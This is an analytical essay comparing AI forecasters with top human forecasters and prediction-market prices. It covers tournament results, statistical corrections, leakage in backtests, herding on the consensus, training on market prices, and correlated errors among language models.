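Metaculus gives bots and people the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing bots with an old human baseline. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and ten Metaculus Pros, people with excellent records on the site, forecast 99 of them. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, and the bots could not see the Pros' answers.

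On a yes/no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what actually happened than the Pros did. The results for the latest season come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

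| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability compared with Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.3% lower |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. It is wide enough to allow a true lead of about 6% for either the Pros or the bots. Even so, two consecutive seasons with almost no gap are good evidence that the best bots have mostly caught up with the Pros since mid-2025. Good Judgment's main objections also don't apply to these tournaments, because the human forecasts were new and the Pros worked as a team. However, the tournaments cover only questions that resolve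 within a few months.

Choosing the right bots was essential, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros in summer. Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

Metaculus's crowd is also hard to beat. Since 2016, its pooled forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period. AI systems now reach similar ranks when competing with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. The standings were provisional, and ranking by total points favors entrants who answer every question, which is easier for software than for people.

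The writer Scott Alexander concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized systems (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The Metaculus results broadly support the first claim. But an AI system can match the best human forecasters without beating a market price, because the price may be at least as accurate as they are.

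### The copier line

Dominus used ForecastBench's data to count the entries that beat the price. The analysis covers 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by August 11, 2026. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions to estimate how much the average gap between its score and the price's score varied by chance.

After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better. The correction is needed because about one in 40 forecasters with no real advantage will get a 95% interval entirely above zero by luck. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would look better by chance, and two did. They were Cassi's entry from May 2026, which had a gap of +0.0220 (interval +0.0055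 to +0.0403), and the superforecasters' median.

Dominus argues that these two results still deserve attention because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is a good defense of the superforecasters' result but a weaker one of Cassi's, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi for having one of the best market scores among hundreds of entries, and Dominus then tested it on many of the same questions.

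On the other hand, the correction makes it nearly impossible for a single good forecaster to stand out. With 527 tests, an entry can pass alone only if its p-value is below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, but 2,000 samples can't produce a p-value below 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to beat the price in practically every sample before any of them could pass. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would have failed with any number of samples, but it would have passed easily if Dominus had tested only Cassi. "None beat the price" therefore means that no entry's result was strong enough to pass after correcting for 527 tests.

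Dominus writes that the 442 entries lost to the price "they were handed", but the test uses the due-date price, which is ten days newer. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the shown price 0.0843. An entry that copied the shown price would therefore have a gap of −0.0076 and might be counted among the 442.

The name "copier line" refers to the score such a person would get. ForecastBench publishes its scores as an index, which for market questions is

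100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − score gap))

where 0.0769 is the average Brier score of the due-date price. These are the main values in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the shown price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the shown price | 68.1 |
| Copying the shown price (the copier line) | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
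| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries, about three quarters, scored no better than they would have by copying the number given in the question. The other quarter scored higher, but some of them may have done so by luck.

The clearest experiment uses ForecastBench's baseline models, which are run twice on identical questions, once with the price shown and once without. Showing the price raised their score in 29 of 30 runs, with a median improvement of about 16 points. Without the price, the models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. They still scored worse than the price alone when they were shown it, so on average their changes to the price made the forecasts worse. These models lack the search tools that the strongest entrants use. Showing the price would probably help a system with search less, because it might find the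 current price or the underlying news itself.

Index values from different dates are not comparable because the formula gives every forecaster a lower index when the set of questions is harder. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and score gap stayed the same, because the price's average Brier score rose as new questions resolved.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It measured how much information forecasts added to the market price, rather than how accurate they were. The AI models added almost none, and larger models did not add more. Superforecasters added much more in the one round with data for them.

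### Small leads on Kalshi and Polymarket

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI forecasters beat the price. It compared 94,453 forecasts with Kalshi and Polymarket prices from the same time. The forecasts came from 18 entries, some of which used the same model with different prompts, and each entry covered at least 600 resolved events. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

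The 95% interval for the score gap was above zero for five entries and below zero for eleven, and two entries could not be distinguished from the price. The table shows the five entries with intervals above zero and some of the others.

| Entry | Score gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +0.0076 | +0.0014 to +0.0136 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt A | +0.0039 | +0.0016 to +0.0063 |
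| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +0.0008 to +0.0073 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +0.0003 to +0.0067 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +0.0002 to +0.0057 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.0030 | −0.0065 to +0.0004 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt D | −0.0065 | −0.0081 to −0.0050 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.0115 | −0.0164 to −0.0067 |
| Qwen 3.5+, prompt B | −0.0342 | −0.0415 to −0.0272 |

Correcting a price improves the score by the square of the price's error, so a forecaster would get a lead of 0.004 by correcting a six-point error in every price, or a 20-point error in one price out of ten.

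Gu and colleagues compared the models with raw prices, so a formula for recalibrating prices might have made some of the same corrections. The overall correction for Polymarket described earlier would improve the Brier score by less than 0.0006, too little to explain these leads. Le's much larger correction for political contracts could explain part of them if political contracts made up a large share of the sample.

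One of the successes in the wider study clearly took more than a formula. In late January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month, while Google's Gemini 3 estimated 22%. Gemini's rationale was that only 0.48 inches had fallen by January 23 and the coming storm would probably add less than an inch. It also identified an inconsistency in the prices. The contract for more than three inches cost more than the one for more than two, even though any month with more than three inches also has more than two. The total stayed below two inches.

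Such cases are exceptions. When Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the price by 70 to 90 points, they were right only about one time in ten. Gu and colleagues also found that language models did much worse on contracts about whether a public figure would mention a particular subject.

Older models did even worse. Gu and colleagues report results for 12 of them from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that pairs AI forecasts with prices from real-money exchanges. Ten scored worse than the price, with DeepSeek R1 furthest behind, while Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly matched the price. Those two also stayed closest to it. About nine in ten of their forecasts were within 15 points of the price, compared with about six in ten for DeepSeek R1.

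### Why do the two tests disagree?

The leads that Gu and colleagues found are mostly too small for ForecastBench to detect. Cassi's interval on ForecastBench implies a standard error of about 0.009. A lead of 0.004 would be two standard errors only if the standard error fell to 0.002, which would take about twenty times as many questions. Several ForecastBench entries could therefore have an undetected advantage like Claude Fable 5's.

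Selection explains part of the difference too. If all 18 of Gu and colleagues' entries were exactly as good as the price, fewer than one would be expected to have an interval above zero by luck. Five did, which is far more, although the five are not independent because the models resemble each other and forecast many of the same events. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that only Gemini 3.1 Pro with prompt A would remain significant after Dominus's kind of correction for 18 tests, which leaves the other four leads plausible but unproven. Its p-value is about 0.0006, well below the cutoff of 0.003 that applies when only one of 18 results passes. With 527 entries, the cutoff would be 0.0001 and the same result would not pass.

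The age of the models also matters. ForecastBench's 527 entries go back to 2024, and many are models nobody would use for forecasting today. All five leading entries in Gu and colleagues' study are recent, and the older models on Prophet Arena mostly lost to the price by wide margins. But Grok 4.5 and several other recent models also lost.

The improvement from older to newer models is also ambiguous because a model that forecasts much worse than the market price can raise its score just by staying closer to the price, without learning anything the market has missed. This may be why the Vaticinus preprint found no increase in the information models add, even as ForecastBench scores improved. But copying can't explain why a model would score better than the current price, because a perfect copy would score the same.

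It is harder to say whether the choice of questions contributed. ForecastBench's consensus may be easier to beat than Kalshi's because no real money is at stake on Manifold or Metaculus. But about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where even a real correction barely affects the score. Lowering a 3% price to a correct 1%, for example, improves the score by only 0.0004 on average. Running the same models on both sets of questions would separate these effects.

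A difference of this size could also arise because the price and the AI's information come from different dates. In ForecastBench, ten days of news improved the price's Brier score by 0.0076, as much as the biggest lead in Gu and colleagues' study. An AI that knows today's news will therefore seem to beat last week's price even if it is no better than today's price. The same mismatch makes an AI limited to last week's news seem worse than today's price, even if it used that news well.

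The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Most AI forecasters score worse than the price, but a few recent ones probably score slightly better. The strongest evidence that any of them beats the price comes from one version of one model.

### When old questions give away the answers

Live tests are slow because researchers have to wait for events to happen. Backtests are much quicker because the AI forecasts events that have already been decided, as if they were still in the future. The danger is leakage, where information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the AI.

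A model may have learned the outcome during training, and telling it to ignore what it learned does not reliably fix this. Search tools can also reveal the outcome, because a search engine may list an article under its original date even though the publisher has since updated it, or an old page may show a new headline in its sidebar. Even a page that never mentions the outcome can hint at it, because people are more likely to write background articles about events that went on to matter.

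A few forecasts that use information from after the outcome are enough to create leads of the size discussed here. Suppose an AI is as accurate as the price on 95% of questions but finds the answers to the other 5%. On those it scores a perfect 0 instead of the price's average of about 0.077, so it leads overall by 0.05 × 0.077, or about 0.004. That equals Claude Fable 5's lead, so even a small share of such forecasts would put Gu and colleagues' results in doubt.

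Leaks are also hard to remove completely. The developers of AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a system reads ten results per question and leaks are spread at random, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak, although not every leak reveals the outcome.

Careful backtests can still be informative, especially when the AI fails to win despite any help it may have had. The Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls for what the model could already know. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market, and its reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Superforecasters did better. For example, they held at 100% for a September 2025 rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so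 the comparison covers little more than a dozen cases.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, but they score the questions that resolve soonest first. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later, so even the superforecasters' lead over the market price is weak evidence about forecasts of the more distant future.

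## How much do AI forecasters copy the consensus?

An AI forecaster can score about as well as the market by repeating the price, and sometimes that is the right choice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a small language model that had to judge whether Israel or Iran had broken their ceasefire by July 11, 2025. The model answered 100% because it relied on a news summary that wrongly reported a violation. The contract was trading at 0.6 cents, which was a strong reason to doubt the summary.

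How far an AI forecaster should move toward the market price depends on how accurate each one is. Suppose the price is typically 5 points away from the best estimate that public information allows, the AI's own estimate is typically 15 points away, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate blend weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives the price 90% of the weight and the AI 10%. If the price is 60% and the AI's own estimate is 40%, the AI should forecast 58%, and that 18-point move from its own estimate is justified deference. Herding means moving further than the evidence in the consensus justifies, for example all the way to 60%.

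If the AI herds by reporting the market price of 60% instead of 58%, its Brier score worsens by only about 0.00025 on average. But readers who can already see the price learn nothing from that forecast. From a forecast of 58%, a reader who knows how much weight the AI gives the price could work out that its own research pointed to 40%.

### How following others stops a crowd from learning

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an information cascade as a decision that no longer depends on the person's private information.

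Suppose people predict in turn whether a bill will pass. The chances are even at first, and each person has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier predictions but not the tips behind them, and people follow their own tip when the evidence is balanced. The bill will in fact fail, but the first two tips happen to be wrong:

| Person | Private tip | Chance of passing, given all they know | Prediction |
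|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 70% | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | 84% | Pass |
| 3 | Fail | 70% | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | 70% | Pass |

The third person's tip cancels one of the earlier two, and the other still favors "pass". The fourth knows that the third would have said "pass" with either tip, so the fourth learns nothing from that prediction and faces the same choice. After 100 predictions of "pass", the public evidence is still only two tips. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) points out that discounting the copied predictions doesn't help, because the two original ones still outweigh a single tip.

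A crowd like this settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 101 people voted based on their own tips instead, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

The cascade depends on people announcing only "pass" or "fail". If they gave probabilities, the third person would say 70% after a "fail" tip and 93% after a "pass" tip, so the fourth could tell which tip the third had received. Forecasting sites and markets use probabilities, which should protect them from strict cascades. A forecaster that copies the displayed number removes this protection, because its forecast is the same whatever its research found.

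Language models can follow each other in a similar way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models choose and rate items from a shared catalog after seeing how many earlier models had recommended each one. The researchers repeated this in separate groups with the same model and items, and compared the groups with models that chose independently. They concluded that these systems are vulnerable to herding and runaway cascades. Recommending items is a different task from estimating probabilities, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly AI forecasters herd.

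Markets have some protection from copying because traders can make money from research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to collect. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no research to reflect.

For example, suppose a court filing reveals whether an event has a 40% or a 60% chance, and reading it takes $50 worth of work. Before anyone reads it, the contract costs 50 cents. Someone who reads it and can trade 1,000 contracts at that price expects to make $100, or $50 after the cost of reading. As more readers trade, the price approaches the correct value, but once it is within 5 cents, the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost. (In the full model, some trading must also happen for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, people who hadn't read the filing could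 infer its contents from the price.)

If an AI could read the filing for $5, research would be worthwhile until the error fell to half a cent, but an AI that only read the price would not reduce the error.

### GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench

The best-known case of copying is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI models on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

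The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Prices range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, so the estimates of anyone who gets the obvious questions right will correlate strongly with them. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, a forecaster whose estimates typically differ from them by 4 points would also have a correlation of 0.994.

The small median distance is stronger evidence of copying, although about half of ForecastBench's market prices are within five points of 0 or 100%, where a forecaster can easily come close without copying. The best reason to suspect copying is that ForecastBench's own models did little better than always forecasting 50% when they couldn't see the price. Such a model is unlikely to come within half a point of the market price by its own reasoning.

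Copying also hid some of the models' progress. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when the models saw the market price and by 0.036 a year when they didn't. The improvement was probably smaller with the price because copying had already brought the weaker models close to the market's score.

Forecasts close to the market price are also common among ForecastBench's leading outside entries. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry in the top 30 were within half a percentage point of a market price, and the share was above 40% for several other entries. These systems may have used the price they were shown, looked up a newer one or reached similar numbers independently, so Dominus treats the figures as evidence only that the forecasts resemble market prices.

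The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise also saw the prices. One wrote that a price of 36% was "about right", and another moved toward a more confident crowd. Their median forecast still scored better than the market price, so forecasters can use the price and still add information to it.

### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times's AI system, which only matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions, found market forecasts through its own research. According to Good Judgment, a week before the September 2025 meeting the system gave its forecast's two starting points as Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities of interest-rate changes.

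Some people had done better than this market, so matching it was not the best possible result. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes the newspaper's Joel Suss as writing that superforecasters beat the market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead in 2025.

Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will move whenever the market moves. It gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures traders swung toward expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. But Good Judgment sells those forecasts and picked the example after the outcome was known, so the example is little help in judging how often ignoring such a swing would have been a mistake.

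The AI didn't always match the market. Before the September 2025 cut, its forecast fell below 90% while the market was in the low 90s, which made it less accurate than the market. Its explanation also doesn't prove what determined its forecasts, because a language model can cite a source that made little difference to its answer. Someone would have to run the system again without access to the trackers to find out.

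### Closer to the analysts, further from the results

For company earnings, the consensus is the average forecast of professional analysts. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. In one version, the models gave their forecasts directly. In the other, they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average and were told to keep it close to zero unless the report contained strong evidence.

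Anchoring the models in this way raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%. It also increased the average error against the earnings companies later reported.

The size of that increase is hard to interpret because the study reports it as 10.798 without a unit. If the unit were dollars per share, the analysts' average would have to be at least $7.80 less accurate than the models' direct forecasts, since the models could adjust that average by no more than $3. That seems unlikely unless a few extreme cases dominate the averages. Anchoring hardly changed how often the models beat the median analyst, but their rate of beating the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points.

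The models saw the analysts' forecasts in both the direct and anchored versions, so the study also can't show that seeing the consensus made them worse. Anchoring didn't make the models more alike either. Their average positions among the analysts ranged from the 37th to the 49th percentile with direct forecasts and from the 30th to the 75th with anchored ones. It is safer to conclude that a forecast can look more professional while becoming less accurate.

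### Running a model with and without the price

A researcher can distinguish copying from agreement by running the same model on the same questions with and without the market price, then scoring both sets of forecasts against outcomes. Suppose the AI's forecast is 40% without the price and 67% when given a price of 70%, a move of 27 points across a 30-point gap. If resolved questions show that the most accurate blend of the AI's original forecast and the price gives the price 60% of the weight, the forecast should have moved only 18 points, to 58%. If the AI had forecast 67% without the price, the same final forecast would be independent support for the market.

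The comparison should average several runs under each condition, because the developers of *AIA Forecaster* found that single runs of their system were unstable.

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts. The contracts were on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call, and the prices were from a week before the call.

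| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the question alone | 0.2635 |
| With news | 0.2372 |
| With the previous call's transcript | 0.2038 |
| With news and transcript | 0.1991 |
| With news, transcript and price | 0.1674 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Giving GPT-5.1 the market price closed just over half of the gap between its score and the market's. The model would have scored better by copying the price exactly, so it gave the price too little weight. Telling it to start from the price, without any additional information, closed almost 90% of the gap.

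*AIA Forecaster* also reports that a language model asked to combine several forecasts of the same event gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. Language models can therefore follow a consensus too closely or too loosely, and changing their instructions can make a large difference.

GPT-5.1's updated forecasts were not copies of the price. Their typical distance from it can be worked out from the last three scores in the table, because a blend's Brier score equals the weighted average of the two separate scores minus a term for how much the forecasts differ:

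0.1392 = 0.7 × 0.1402 + 0.3 × 0.1470 − 0.7 × 0.3 × average squared difference

The average squared difference is about 0.0145, which corresponds to a typical distance of 12 points.

Despite that distance, the model may have added very little. The blend beat the market by 0.0010, which is roughly one standard error if all 856 contracts were independent. The contracts came from only 70 earnings calls, so the real standard error is probably larger. The updated forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts, and the price scored better on 42 of them. Kim and colleagues emphasize that the model did better on 17 of the 30 such contracts priced between 50 and 60 cents, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a quarter of the time. The model did better on only one of the 14 priced above 70 cents.

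### Prices in search results and training data

An AI forecaster can still find the market price when the prompt leaves it out, because a search can return the exchange's own page or a news article that quotes the odds. Bastani and colleagues warn that more capable models may search for prediction markets even when no one tells them to.

Levy checked 1,024 AI-written news summaries about 512 Polymarket contracts for market prices. One summary contained the exact current price, seven had a figure close to it, and ten had outdated prices. This is a low rate, but a system that runs many searches per question has more chances to find a price. Blocking exchange websites removes the most direct source, but news articles can also quote prices, so a careful test also has to search everything the model read for quoted odds.

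A model can also learn to imitate the market during training. Levy trained small language models by rewarding them for matching Polymarket prices, because outcomes are a noisy training signal. For example, the right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but if rewards were based on outcomes, a model that said 100% would get a higher reward than one that said one in six whenever a six came up.

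To measure the effect of this noise, Levy used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. He trained some models on the true answers. For others, he treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with 0 or 100 at random, so that an answer of 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. After 512 examples, the first group solved about 75% of the problems. The second solved about 65%, no better than models that had learned only how to format their answers. When Levy tried training on the outcomes of real events, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. He later wrote that a known weakness in his training method makes these outcome-based results less reliable, so they don't show that training on outcomes can't work.

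Prices are a steadier target, but they teach the model the market's regular errors. For a price p and a forecast q, the reward was

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. Take the contracts from the first section that cost 10 cents and pay out 7% of the time. A forecast of 10% earns −0.325, while the more accurate 7% earns −0.331. Training therefore discourages the model from correcting the favorite-longshot bias.

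Random errors in the prices a model trains on do less harm than systematic ones. If some prices are too high and others too low for no reason visible in the news, the model can't learn which are which, and it may learn the correct average relationship between news and probabilities. It could then be more accurate than some of those prices. But if an error recurs in recognizable circumstances, the model can learn to reproduce it. An AI forecaster would have to avoid these recurring errors to improve on the market.

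After training, Levy's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, received an average reward of −0.415, compared with −0.62 for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaked prices probably don't explain the difference. Levy calculates that the four leaks in the summaries used for this comparison could change it by at most 0.039. That calculation averages the leaks' effect over all 512 contracts, but the evaluation used only the last 128. If all four leaks were in that group, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the gap of about 0.2.

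However, the reward measures closeness to the market price, so the result doesn't show which model was better at predicting events. A developer who wants the steadiness of prices without their known biases could recalibrate the prices before using them as targets. If the 10-cent contracts had a target of 7%, the correct forecast would earn the highest reward. Recalibration would remove only errors that someone had already measured.

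## Do AI forecasters share the crowd's errors, and can they make them worse?

Training on market prices can teach a model the market's systematic errors. A model that has never seen a price may still make those errors, because it learned about the world from much of the same news and commentary that traders read. AI forecasters from different companies could then all err in the same direction, and someone who consulted three of them would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. If these systems also trade, their shared error could move the price.

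### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for shared errors using 568 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro gave the questions to three 2024-generation models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompts included each question's title and background, but the models could not search for news. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a 30% forecast has an error of +0.3 if the event doesn't happen and −0.7 if it does.

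On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs of models and was never below 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". All three also overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Their Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, about twice the human crowd's 0.084.

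Many of the questions were years old, so the models may have learned some answers in training. To account for this, Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right. The correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before.

### How much of the correlation is chance?

A high correlation between two forecasters' errors doesn't prove that they share a bias. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question have an error correlation of 1, because they always miss by the same amount in the same direction. A forecaster who always says 30% and one who always says 70% also have an error correlation of 1.

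The reason is that everyone who forecasts a question faces the same outcome. If r is the probability that an ideal reader of the public evidence would give, as in the first section, then

forecast − outcome = (forecast − r) + (r − outcome)

A forecaster's own mistake is the difference between the forecast and r. The difference between r and the outcome is chance, which is identical for all forecasters, so their errors can correlate even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose chance adds 0.08 to everyone's Brier score, and two forecasters make unrelated mistakes of typically 20 points, which add 0.04 to each score. The correlation between their errors is then 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67.

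Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. But as the example shows, two people whose mistakes are unrelated could easily score above 0.3 on yes/no questions. A fair comparison would use individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for chance. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus its squared average error, and it is about 0.163 for these three models. With a correlation of 0.77, a typical pair shares about 0.125 of that variance. Chance accounts for at most 0.084, the human crowd's whole Brier score. Subtracting 0.084 from the shared and total variance leaves 0.041 and 0.079, so the correlation between the models' own mistakes is at least 0.041 / 0.079, or about 0.5. If chance accounts for less, the correlation is higher, up to 0.77.

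Even this remainder is partly due to missing information rather than bias. The human forecasters could read the news, while the models saw only the question and its background, so the models would make similar mistakes even without a shared bias.

The lean toward "yes" is better evidence of a common bias. Random errors would be too high on some questions and too low on others, so they should largely cancel over 568 questions. If the questions are independent, the three average errors are four to eight standard errors from zero.

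### Better measures and newer models

A cleaner test would use questions whose outcome no longer depends on chance. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) comes close, because its models had to determine how prediction-market questions had resolved. The correlation between models' errors was 0.53 for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama, 0.58 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. The models often failed together when the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

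Another approach is to subtract a good reference forecast, such as the market price, instead of the outcome. But the price has errors too. If it is 10% and the right probability is 7%, two forecasters who correctly say 7% will appear to share a three-point error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses a breakdown into bias, information and noise to separate systematic error from scatter, but it compares differently trained versions of one model, so it can't show which mistakes different companies' models share.

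In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set the asset's true value themselves, so the right answer didn't depend on chance. They varied the price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly it traded on the gap between price and true value, subtracted that effect from its trades, and correlated the remainders across models. Their figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5, and the correlation was higher among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the link with capability rests on only seven models, and some of the remainder could be a sensible response to risk rather than error.

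Studies of newer models on real events mostly compare the forecasts with each other. This avoids the effect of chance on outcomes but counts shared knowledge as similarity. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the models improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. That gain equals the diversity of the forecasts, by the identity in the section on crowds, so a model's probabilities were typically about four percentage points from the group's average. The models could have agreed this closely because they were all right about the stronger team or because they all overrated it.

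Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. They work for Mantic, one of the AI forecasting companies in the Bright Line Watch comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while those from Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, whereas leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, so its value came from how its forecasts differed from the others. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers chose the combination and scored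 it on the same 113 questions.

How much models agree with each other also depends on the task. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, asked six leading models to predict stock returns from news headlines and found substantial disagreement, which they attribute to differences in how the models reason about causes.

Giving every model the same news may lead them to make the same mistakes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models up to ten news snippets per question. With the news, accuracy on 25 entertainment questions fell from 68% to 56% for Claude 3.7, from 68% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 64% to 44% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 got one more question right. In one example, a model changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading headlines that US tariffs on China were likely to reach 150%. News did, however, improve forecasts on finance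 questions.

### How many independent forecasters are three models worth?

If N forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

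| Forecasters | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Spiro puts the three models' effective number at about 1.3, but the formula gives 3 / 2.54, or 1.18. It would give 1.3 for an unlimited number of such models. If the correlation is about 0.5, as the rough correction suggests, the effective number for three models is 1.5.

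The formula has the same problem with chance. Perfect forecasters would all give the same probabilities, so their error correlation would be 1 and they would count as a single forecaster, although none had made a mistake. A low effective number of forecasters means that adding similar ones won't help much, but it doesn't mean their forecasts are poor.

The highest error correlation comes from stock picks. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average single model.

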